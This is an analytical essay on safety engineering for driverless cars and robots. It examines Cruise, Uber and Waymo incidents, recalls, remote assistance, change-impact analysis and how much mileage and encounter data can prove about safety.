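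Stranded Cruise cars had blocked streets and drawn heavy criticism, and Koopman suspects that this influenced the decision to design the cars to pull over. A stationary car can cause a second crash or hold up an ambulance, but waiting a minute usually delays other road users by only a minute, while moving too soon can cause permanent injury.

### What Cruise and regulators found later

Cruise recalled 950 driving systems and developed an update that, it said, would have kept the car stationary. Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. That is rare for one car, but 950 cars driving an illustrative 100 miles a day each would cover 10 million miles in 105 days and 100 million in a little under three years.

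California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks after the accident. The company's first two written reports to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had left out the dragging. NHTSA responded with a consent order that included a $1.5 million penalty (Chapman, 2024, *NHTSA*). In November 2024 Cruise also agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). A law firm hired by Cruise had earlier concluded that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead regulators.

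Whatever the motive, the two reports omitted the part of the accident that the fallback caused. An analyst who relied on them would have had no reason to question whether a car should pull over after hitting someone.

### Slowing down is not stopping

In the Cruise accident, the software did not detect the danger under the car. On 20 April 2026, a Waymo car with no passengers came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. Its software detected water that might be impossible to cross, but the car slowed down and drove on. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 driving systems that, because of this defect, might slow down for such water on faster roads but not stop. A car that enters the water can lose control.

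Slowing down is a sensible response to many kinds of doubt, because it gives the software more time and makes any impact less severe. It doesn't make deep water passable. A promise that the car "responds cautiously" when unsure is therefore too vague to check. The requirement has to state how much doubt should stop the car for each type of danger, and how far away. At 40 miles per hour, or 17.9 metres per second, a car that brakes moderately at 3 metres per second squared needs

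17.9² / (2 × 3) ≈ 53 metres

to stop, plus the distance it covers before the brakes act. The software would have to judge the water from at least that far away, or approach more slowly. If engineers make it too cautious, the car will stop for puddles, possibly with faster traffic behind it.

Waymo's interim remedy, which in effect narrowed the operational design domain, avoided much of this difficulty. On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. It was still developing the final remedy when it filed the recall report on 6 May.

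### Robots that fall when they lose power

On many machines, the emergency stop cuts the power, which works even when the computer has failed. A wheeled robot can have brakes that clamp shut without power and hold it in place. But a robot that balances on legs needs its motors to stay upright, so cutting the power may make it fall.

For a rough idea of the danger, treat a humanoid robot 1.7 metres tall as a stiff, uniform rod that topples about its feet. Its head hits the floor at

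√(3 × 9.8 × 1.7) ≈ 7 metres per second,

or about 25 kilometres an hour, and on the way down it can hit anyone within 1.7 metres. A real robot would probably buckle at the knees, and friction in its joints would slow the fall. A robot on four legs is usually lower and may simply sink to the ground. But somebody who presses the emergency button because a humanoid has trapped a colleague's hand could bring the robot down on that colleague.

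Designers can make the robot crouch or sit before the power goes off. This is usually a better stop, but it needs working motors, sensors and balance software for another second or two. If the fault is in that software, the robot may fall anyway. Engineers can reduce this dependence by giving the crouch its own simple controller, and they can keep people out of falling distance while the robot is working. They also need to test the stop on the real robot in different postures and with a load in its hands.

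### When a whole fleet stops at once

On 20 December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Many Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and had passed thousands of them that day. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from *remote assistance*, a person elsewhere who gives it information or advice without driving it. So many cars sent requests during the outage that some waited a long time for an answer.

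Waiting for confirmation is reasonable for one uncertain car at one dark junction. The difficulty came when a single power failure led many cars to request confirmation at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 assistants each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On a normal day, ten requests arrive each minute and nobody waits long. During a power failure, 60 arrive each minute, so the queue grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are standing at junctions, and the last of them will wait another five minutes.

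To find this hazard, the analysts have to include the whole fleet and its remote staff, and ask which events could make many cars need help at once. Analyzing a single car would miss it, just as testing two detectors separately does not show how often both miss the same person. A stopped robotaxi may delay a fire engine even if it hits nobody, and fire engines are more likely to be on the road during a citywide emergency.

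### The Uber death in Tempe

When Uber tested self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, its fallback sat in the driver's seat. The operator had to watch the road, keep her hands near the steering wheel and take over in an emergency. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars, a modified Volvo, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at a place without a crosswalk. It hit her at 39 miles per hour. NTSB investigators reconstructed how the software had interpreted her:

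| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
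| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. It therefore repeatedly treated a woman walking across the road as a new object with no history of movement. The software had no built-in assumption that pedestrians cross outside crosswalks. It could predict such a crossing only if it continuously classified the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

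Uber knew that people crossed the road outside crosswalks, both there and elsewhere. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they occasionally met such pedestrians, and its training prepared operators for them. But the company left the hazard to the operators and did not require the software to handle it.

Once the software had recognised the danger, its braking rules left little chance of a good outcome. Uber worried about false alarms, so if avoiding a crash would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the software did nothing for one second and did not alert the operator. After that second, it braked hard only if this could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. Uber had ruled out emergency braking that would only make a crash less severe.

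The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of what harder braking could have done. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second (43 miles per hour) and was about 22.3 metres from her. With immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared, it would have reached her at

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3) ≈ 7.8 metres per second,

or about 17 miles per hour. However, Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared in each second. Within that limit, the car would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 miles per hour. Removing the one-second delay would therefore have achieved fairly little unless the engineers had also allowed the brakes to act faster.

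The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not rank competing commands. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The factory system avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. After her death, Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's system on.

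### The probable cause and the contributing factors

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her. According to records from her phone, she was streaming a television programme. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds. The investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, and would probably have avoided the woman or hit her at a lower speed.

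The NTSB lists Uber's own failures separately, as contributing factors: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of the operators, and a lack of adequate measures against the inattention that automation encourages. It attributes all three to a poor safety culture. It also names the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

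The fallback failed that evening because the operator was distracted, but so much depended on one person because of failures in risk assessment. About five months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. A new tablet had made it easier to record events, which had been the second operator's job. But the second operator had also helped watch the road, and their presence had reminded the first to keep watching. Cameras filmed the remaining operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Adding a safety instruction that the operator must pay attention would not have replaced the second operator or made supervisors check the recordings more often.

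### Watching a machine that rarely fails

*Automation complacency* is the tendency of people to monitor an automated system less carefully than they should. The NTSB report cites evidence of it from simulated industrial plants, air traffic control, aviation and the grounding of a passenger ship. Complacency is lower when the task is simple. People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so making a machine more reliable can make its supervisor more likely to miss a failure when one occurs.

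This can cancel out an improvement in the software. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a car makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and its operator catches 99 in 100 of them. An accident then happens every 100,000 miles. A new version makes a mistake only every 10,000 miles, but the operator, who now has little to do, catches just 80 in 100. An accident then happens every 50,000 miles, twice as often as before. To benefit from the better software, the company has to keep the operator's success rate above 90%, and the software's test results do not measure that rate.

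The operator deliberately broke the rules by streaming a television programme, but the case may still be relevant to people whose attention drifts despite their efforts. The NTSB calls prolonged visual distraction a typical effect of complacency, which seems plausible for someone who had completed the same route 73 times with the automation in control. Either way, a hazard analysis has to cover foreseeable misuse as well as honest lapses, and Uber already had cameras that could have revealed either.

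### A wrong answer in Austin

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. A Waymo car with nobody inside correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the prompt, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied "No", which set the car moving again, and it drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

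Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four before the Waymo and one after it, and nobody crashed. The human drivers on the scene therefore did no better than the agent, and the Waymo had at least stopped at first. Texas officials had already reported at least 19 illegal passings by Waymo cars, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

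The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause or explained the agent's answer. The agent might have had a poor view, misunderstood the prompt or answered too quickly. Each would call for a different remedy, such as better video, clearer wording or more time.

Wrongly answering "No" is the more dangerous mistake, because the car may then drive past children who are crossing the road, while a wrong "Yes" makes it wait a little longer than necessary. Designers could require more evidence for "No", such as a second agent's agreement. They could also program the car to stay put as long as its own cameras detect an extended stop arm. These rules would cause some unnecessary delays, and the wait for a second agent would be longest when many cars needed help at once.

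### Giving people a job they can do

People can still be a valuable fallback. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the collision in Tempe or made it less severe. Koopman argues that a safety driver inside the Cruise car could have prevented the dragging, and might have slowed down before the first impact. Both were realistic tasks for someone present and watching the road.

After the Tempe crash, Uber took steps to keep its operators watching the road. It put a second person back in each car and installed a camera that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. It limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a compulsory break after two. Any employee could ask for testing to stop over a safety concern. The NTSB concluded that these changes began to address the problem. Because they require two people in every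 car, they suit a test programme much better than a commercial fleet without drivers.

A remote assistant cannot replace a driver in an emergency that lasts a second or two. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already dragging the woman. Remote help is better suited to a machine that has already stopped, can safely stay where it is, and does not move until the person has assessed the scene.

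The response to a collision in Santa Monica, California, in early 2026 came closer to that arrangement. A pupil got out of a car in a queue and hurried into the road, where a Waymo travelling at 17 miles per hour braked but still hit her. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the Waymo stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote assistant called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb. In the Cruise accident, the car had pulled over without waiting for anyone. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors had done so.

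Companies can also test their remote agents the way they test their software. They could mix recorded scenes with known answers into the agents' normal work and measure how often the agents are wrong and how long they take, including during a simulated power failure. But if a fleet sent 10,000 prompts a day and its agents answered 99.9% of them correctly, ten answers a day would still be wrong, and any of them could send a car past a school bus.

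## An approval holds for one software version in stated conditions

A driverless car can also pass a stopped school bus without a remote agent making a mistake. In September 2025, Waymo cars began driving on while buses still had their stop arms out. An old feature set them moving, but it had not caused this before Waymo changed another part of the software, which predicts what other road users are about to do.

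The evidence behind an approval covers one version of the software, running on particular hardware in stated conditions. When any of these changes, part of that evidence no longer applies. The machine may be as safe as before, or safer, but nobody can tell from the old results. The Ariane 5 engineers had this problem when they reused guidance software whose good record came from a different rocket.

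Software changes are the easiest to notice, because a company decides on them and usually tests them. Companies also decide to change how a machine is used, for example by sending city taxis onto freeways or running 50 warehouse robots instead of 20, but managers may do this without asking the people who did the safety analysis. Changes in the surroundings are harder to catch because the machine's maker doesn't decide on them. No release board meets when a warehouse issues yellow vests or a road crew sets out cones at midnight.

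The stated conditions can be wider than the conditions in which the cars drive on a given day. In a statement filed with a California regulator, Waymo (2026) includes all times of day and night in its operational design domain, but notes that it may change the operating parameters of some or all of its cars at various times. This flexibility is useful because it lets the company keep cars away from flooded roads at short notice. But a good record under today's restrictions is weak evidence of how the cars will perform after the company lifts those restrictions.

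### What to ask about a change

In a *change-impact analysis*, engineers take the hazard analysis of the approved machine and work out what a proposed change does to it. For a change to one part of the software, they might ask:

- Which other parts use its output, and what do they assume about it?
- Which commands could now come at a dangerous moment?
- Which test results depended on the old behaviour and need repeating?
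- What must the machine never do, even if the changed part is wrong?
- What would the fleet's records show first if the change had made something worse, and who could withdraw it?

Software teams already use *regression testing*, which means running the old tests on a new version to check that whatever worked before still works. This takes little effort and catches many mistakes, but the old tests cover situations that seemed important for the old version. If that version never drove off in front of a school bus with its stop arm out, the team may have had little reason to test for that.

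Tracing what a change affects is much harder with a learned component. An engineer who edits one rule can often list the parts that depend on it, whereas retraining a network can alter its output for any input, including inputs unlike the new training data. Nearly everything a car does also depends on predicting what other road users will do, so a list of the parts that use those predictions might include most of the driving software. Starting with a short list of things the car must never do, and testing the new version against each one, is then more practical.

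### An old feature and a new prediction

Waymo designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, the problem with school buses appeared only with the software release of 20 August 2025. This release reached much of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the software predicted the intentions of others. When a car was stopping or had stopped for a school bus, the software could now classify the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the way.

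The filing mentions no failed sensor, and the feature for keeping out of the way worked as intended. In STPA terms, the car had a wrong process model. It registered the bus as waiting to get past, but the extended arm meant that the bus would stay stopped and children might be crossing.

In the first event that Waymo later traced to this behaviour, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then proceeded before the bus's arm had retracted. Waymo found the event through its own monitoring. On the same day in Atlanta, a car left a side street, stopped for a school bus, and then drove around its front, near pupils who were getting off. It is unclear whether these were the same event. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency learned of the Atlanta incident from the media and began investigating on 17 October. The agency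 thought it very likely that there had been other incidents, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such passings. On 30 October, its Field Safety Committee decided to release a correction outside the normal schedule. Waymo validated the correction, began installing it on 5 November and had it on all 3,067 affected driving systems by 17 November. The company knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions.

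Trying the August release on a few cars first would probably not have exposed the problem. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 15 million miles during the 51 days in which the citations occurred, or roughly 1.2 million miles per citation. A one-week trial on 5% of Waymo's cars would have covered 100,000 miles, with an expected 0.08 citations. The cars must have passed school buses more often than they were cited, since the first known passing did not lead to a citation, but a week of ordinary driving could easily have looked normal. A closed-track test with a parked school bus and its stop arm extended might well have revealed the fault in an afternoon, but someone would first have had to suspect that a change to predictions could affect how the car treats a bus.

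Once Waymo knew the cause, it could in principle have gone back to the previous release, which had not shown this behaviour. The filing gives no reason for choosing a correction instead. A good reason might be that the older version had faults that the August release fixed.

Waymo could also have kept its cars off the road when pupils were travelling, as the Austin school district asked. Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo to ask whether it would. Waymo said that it considered its recent fixes sufficient and would not suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By then the district had recorded 19 illegal school bus passings. In one, a pupil who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five of the 19 came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates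 would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. Some of the cars in those five cases may not yet have received the update, so the count alone does not prove that the update failed.

### Most of the incidents came after the fix

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether an earlier recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified in its first investigation happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the correction. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the agency has not published the total. Opening a query also does not mean that NHTSA has found the remedy inadequate.

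A majority of the incidents could have come after the fix even if it helped, because the period after it was much longer than the period before. The earlier period lasted about nine weeks, from mid-September to 17 November 2025. Suppose schools were open for 36 of the 50 weeks from then until the query, cars met school buses equally often throughout, and NHTSA counted incidents over the whole time. If the fix had done nothing, 36 of every 45 incidents, or 80%, would have come after it. A share of 60% would mean the weekly rate had fallen by more than half, while a share of 90% would mean it had more than doubled. The published wording, "a majority", fits either case. Even so, cars kept passing school buses after the fix, which a company would not expect if it thought it had solved the problem.

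The recall was also narrower than the investigation. Waymo corrected one cause, the car's tendency to drive on to avoid blocking another vehicle. NHTSA was investigating the hazard, and its definition covered passing a school bus at any time while the stop arm is out, for any reason. The Austin incident of 12 January 2026, in which a car passed a bus after a remote agent gave a wrong answer, meets that definition, but changing the car's priorities would not have prevented it. A correction can therefore pass its validation while the hazard remains. Before declaring the hazard under control, engineers would have to list and check the other ways a car could end up passing a bus.

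Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This is encouraging, because the period includes the end of one school year and the start of another. But a car gets a citation only if someone sees or records it passing a school bus and an authority acts on it. NHTSA's data on incidents after the fix should be more informative, if the agency publishes the data with dates.

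### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo's move to carry passengers on freeways in 2025 was clearly a change of use, not a routine release. The company had first driven millions of miles on freeways with employees and guests, and run closed-course tests and extensive simulation, according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*. It also worked on new procedures with the highway police in Arizona and California, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Will Finally Let Its Cars Take The Freeway*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved an expanded operational design domain on 21 November 2025, and Waymo submitted an updated passenger safety plan for it in *Advice Letter 0004*.

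The change matters because a faster car needs more distance to stop. A car travelling at 25 miles per hour that brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs about 21 metres. At 65 miles per hour, the limit on some of these freeways, it needs about 141 metres. If the software reliably recognises a row of cones from 60 metres away, a car braking at that rate can stop in time on a city street but not on a freeway, although the detector and its test score are the same. The car could brake harder or steer away, but at night it might have traffic close behind it or beside it.

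The table combines the filing for the first freeway recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), with reports of the later events.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned works in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operation dealt with closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction | Restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 driving systems and installed new software |
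| 1 October to 6 November | Eight entries into closed lanes | Updated the software on 6 November to reduce such entries |
| 9 November | Three cars entered lanes that a crew had closed with cones | Stopped freeway driving nationwide after California's ban, and filed a second recall |

The 13 entries for April and May are probably a minimum, because Waymo wrote that its committee had also considered "other events". In May, a couple said their Waymo had sped through a construction zone with police following, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

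Press accounts differ on the autumn dates. Chen (2026), in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, describes entries at Burlingame on separate occasions. The filing for the second recall, 26E086, is the better source. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, and Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, both draw on it and report eight entries up to 6 November and three on 9 November. Wilkins places the software update between the two groups.

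A day after the last three entries, according to Rivers, a Waymo tried to overtake police cars that were holding back traffic and briefly drove onto the shoulder. On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A spokesperson called its freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide. Its second recall, filed on 19 November, covers 4,488 cars. At the end of the month, Waymo still had no final remedy and, as with the floods in April, was keeping its cars away from the danger in the meantime.

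More entries followed each of Waymo's first three responses, but some of the responses may have been weaker than others. The June software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other freeway hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo began resuming freeway operations on 25 June and had the software on every car by 29 June. The next reported entries came in October, at least 14 weeks after freeway driving restarted.

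That gap could mean that the software helped, or that few cars were using freeways for part of the summer. "Operations" resumed on 25 June, but paying passengers may not have been back on freeways that day, and Chen says only that the freeway service returned in the summer. Nobody outside the company can tell the two explanations apart without knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove each week or, better still, how many closures they encountered.

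The number of entries is also a poor guide to how many different situations the software mishandled. Five of the six Phoenix entries happened on one day, and so did all seven in the Bay Area. A human driver may correctly read a closure that the previous driver misread, but cars with the same software, approaching the same cones in the same light, are likely to repeat the mistake until somebody closes the road to all of them. The first entry can therefore serve as a warning for the rest of the fleet. In Phoenix, a car entered a closure on 11 April, but the committee did not begin its meetings until 20 April, the day after five more cars had done so.

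The first recall covered only the fifth generation of Waymo's driving system, while the second covers the fifth and sixth. Sixth-generation cars may also have started using freeways after June. If so, evidence that the corrected software worked on the older cars would not automatically apply to the newer ones, because different sensors can register a cone differently.

### What an analysis of the changes could have named

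The following inferences rely on hindsight, which makes hazards easy to find. They do not show that Waymo's engineers failed to ask these questions.

| Change | Hazard that a team could probably have named | Detail that it could easily have missed |
|---|---|---|
| New method of predicting others' intentions | The car drives past a school bus while the arm is out | The car does so in order not to block the bus |
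| Driving on freeways | The car enters a closed lane at speed, close to workers | The car passes between cones while avoiding another hazard |
| New software after a closure incident | The car recognises some closures but not others | Which arrangements of signs and cones still defeat it |

For the school buses, an analyst could have started from the command to drive on and asked when it would be dangerous, which would obviously include when a bus has its arm out. The analyst could then have asked what might still produce the command in that situation. The car might not detect the arm, a remote agent might give a wrong answer, or another rule might take priority. An engineer who knew the software would then have looked for rules that make a stopped car move, and would have found the one about keeping out of the way. That rule depended on predictions, which the August release was about to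 change.

This reasoning leads to the constraint that the car stays where it is while the arm is out, whatever the software predicts the bus will do. Waymo's correction moved in this direction, so that avoiding blocking others no longer outweighs staying put for the bus. A constraint like this makes an approval less fragile, because engineers can replace the prediction software without having to reconsider the approval. The constraint needs exceptions, since a police officer may wave the car on or an ambulance may need the space. The correction also needs to be analysed, because a car that stays put more often is more likely to block an ambulance.

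The freeway hazard was even easier to identify. Road workers stand in closed lanes, and a company that had spent years preparing for freeways had almost certainly thought of them. If so, it either misjudged how reliably its cars would recognise a closure or failed to foresee the different ways a car could enter one. JPL's experts likewise identified the false touchdown signal before Mars Polar Lander was lost, but then accepted evidence that it was under control.

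However, an analyst could have looked for the kind of problem behind the May entries beforehand. In the December 2025 recall, Waymo had described cars that put keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, which is sensible in itself, ahead of staying stopped for a school bus. In the June 2026 recall, it described cars "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" over staying out of a construction zone. Both involve a wrong order of priorities. After the first recall, an analyst could have gone through the software's other priorities and asked where else a rule for avoiding trouble could take a car somewhere it must never go. Closed lanes would have been a reasonable candidate. That search would not have covered the Phoenix entries, in which the cars did not recognise the closure signs.

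Waymo's other recall of 19 November followed a collision. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the car obeyed an officer directing traffic, and something then briefly hid the officer from view. By Rivers's account, the car failed to stay stopped. Waymo had completed the update for this fault on 6 November. Uber's software in Tempe had discarded a woman's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her, and an analyst who knew that case might similarly ask what a car does when the person it is responding to disappears behind a van.

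The main argument against analysing every change is that it delays repairs. Waymo began installing the school-bus correction six days after deciding on it. If each correction had to wait for a month of workshops, cars would keep passing school buses in the meantime. This objection is a good one if the company keeps operating as before, but it is weaker if the company can first narrow the conditions in which its cars drive, as Waymo did when it restricted freeway driving in April and May. A restriction keeps the cars out of the dangerous conditions while engineers work, and the harder decision is when to lift it. In April, Waymo lifted its restriction after making changes aimed at closures like those in Phoenix, and within a month its cars had entered closures in a different way.

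### Waymo's replies and the missing evidence

Waymo mainly replies that no collisions were linked to the school-bus defect and that no collisions or injuries occurred in the closed-lane events behind the November recall. It also stresses that it filed the recalls voluntarily, and it stopped freeway driving in other states although California's order did not require that. These points deserve weight, especially the pauses, which limited the risk while engineers looked for causes.

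The absence of collisions is weaker evidence about how dangerous the entries were. Suppose none of the 24 reported freeway entries led to a collision. If each had carried a one-in-ten chance of one, the probability of that record would still be 0.9²⁴, or about 8%. The entries were also not independent, because several cars often entered the same closure on the same day, when the workers may all have been in one place. The record therefore rules out a very high risk of collision per entry, but the risk could still have been serious.

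Waymo also says that its cars outperform comparable human drivers, and its Safety Board considered how often people illegally pass school buses before deciding on the December recall. Such comparisons matter for deciding whether robotaxis should be on the road, but they do not show whether a particular release was ready. A fleet can be safer than human drivers overall and still become more dangerous around school buses from one version to the next, so the parents in Austin had reason to compare the September software with the July software.

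The filings contain little of the information needed for that comparison. For the school-bus correction, Waymo mentions "successful validation" without describing the tests, the pass mark or the number of bus encounters. It does not explain how it tested the August release around buses, or whether anyone analysed how the new predictions would affect the older feature. Waymo left the field for the defect's cause blank in both the school-bus filing and the first freeway filing, although the description of the defect gives some of this information. Neither filing mentions a hazard analysis of the change, before or after the events.

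Waymo may have done a thorough hazard analysis. Webb, Smith and colleagues, who are engineers at the company, write in *Waymo's safety methodologies and safety readiness determinations* that a decision to deploy rests partly on a thorough analysis of risks specific to the operational design domain. The recall form does not call for that analysis, so its absence from the form does not show that Waymo skipped it. But outsiders cannot tell whether the analysts missed the hazard, named it and underestimated it, or specified a safeguard that then failed, and each would need a different improvement.

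NHTSA asked for much of this in *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, a letter to Waymo dated 3 December 2025. It requested every related test, simulation and analysis, with the measures and criteria Waymo used, and every relevant design change since March 2020, with the reasons for it. It also requested Waymo's account of the failure modes, the exact software version in each incident, and the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Broken down by software version, the number of encounters would show whether the August release made the cars worse and whether the November correction made them better, which the number of citations cannot show.

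## What testing, simulation and fleet records can show

NHTSA's request for encounter counts points to the main alternative to hazard analysis, which is to measure how often a machine hurts people. A crash record covers the whole machine in its real surroundings, including its brakes, its remote staff and the drivers around it. It also includes harm from causes that no analyst imagined. Someone with a long, good record could reasonably question the need for a fault tree. The strength of this evidence depends first on how rare the harm is.

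### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Suppose that a car has the same small probability *r* of a fatal failure in every mile. The probability that it drives *n* miles without one is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*rn*). To claim with confidence *C* that the true rate is below *r*, a developer must drive so far that a car with rate *r* would have had only a 1 − *C* chance of a clean record. Setting e^(−*rn*) equal to 1 − *C* gives

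*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *r*.

In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so

*n* ≈ 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock estimated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Waymo says its fleet now drives more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate, it could cover the same distance in about 16 months. Distance is therefore less of an obstacle than it was in 2016, at least for the largest operator.

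However, the formula assumes no deaths. If one death occurs, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Even a fleet whose true death rate was 80% below the human rate would have a 45% chance of at least one death in its first 275 million miles. Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers, rather than just no worse, can take far more miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a death rate 20% below the human rate would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that a fleet's injury rate is no higher than the 2013 rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

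The calculation treats the death rate as fixed, which assumes that the software and conditions stay the same and that each mile is independent of the others. Neither assumption holds for a working fleet. Strictly, every software change restarts the count of miles, although in practice nobody would restart it for a corrected label on the passenger screen. When several cars misread the same row of cones, they provide little more information than one car would.

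A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything about a car except its miles. Developers take many precautions before the first drive, so the contributor asks how much the driving adds to the confidence they already have. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a car's death rate is either 1 or 10 per 100 million miles, and that it drives 20 million miles without a death. A team that was 90% sure of the lower rate beforehand should now be 98% sure, while a team that was 50% sure should now be 86% sure. The first team ends up more confident because of evidence it had before the drive, and a good hazard analysis could be part of that evidence. Counting earlier evidence makes the problem more manageable, but the contributor adds that strong claims remain hard to prove.

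### A thousand encounters without a failure

The formula also works for encounters. Suppose a car meets 1,000 stopped school buses and never passes one illegally. With 95% confidence, its failure rate is below 3/1,000, or 0.3%. At that rate, it could still pass up to about 30 buses illegally in the next 10,000 encounters. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, the car would need about 30,000 encounters without a failure, and a new software version would need another 30,000.

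These figures are too optimistic if the encounters resemble one another. If the 1,000 encounters took place at 50 bus stops, with 20 at each, and the outcome depended only on the layout of the stop, they would count as only 50 independent successes, and the limit on the failure rate would rise to about 6%. Even if Starship's 4,000 or so successful passes of the Tallinn junction had been independent and in the same conditions as the accident, they would have ruled out only failure rates above about one in 1,300.

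Tests on a closed track are especially useful for rare situations. In a week, engineers can stage a situation that a car might meet only once a month on the road, and they can choose the software version, lighting and layout. But someone first has to recognise that a situation, such as a stopped school bus, is worth staging or counting separately.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes the most informative record of a driverless fleet. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares the crashes it must report to NHTSA with police-reported crashes of ordinary passenger vehicles in the same areas, whoever was at fault. Its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed, and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death.

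The first figure means about 180 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020 for human drivers over the same distance. Chance cannot explain such a large difference. A rough calculation that allows for random variation in Waymo's crash count puts the reduction between about 79% and 85%. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too small for a reliable comparison.

The results vary by city:

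| Area | Waymo's miles, in millions | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
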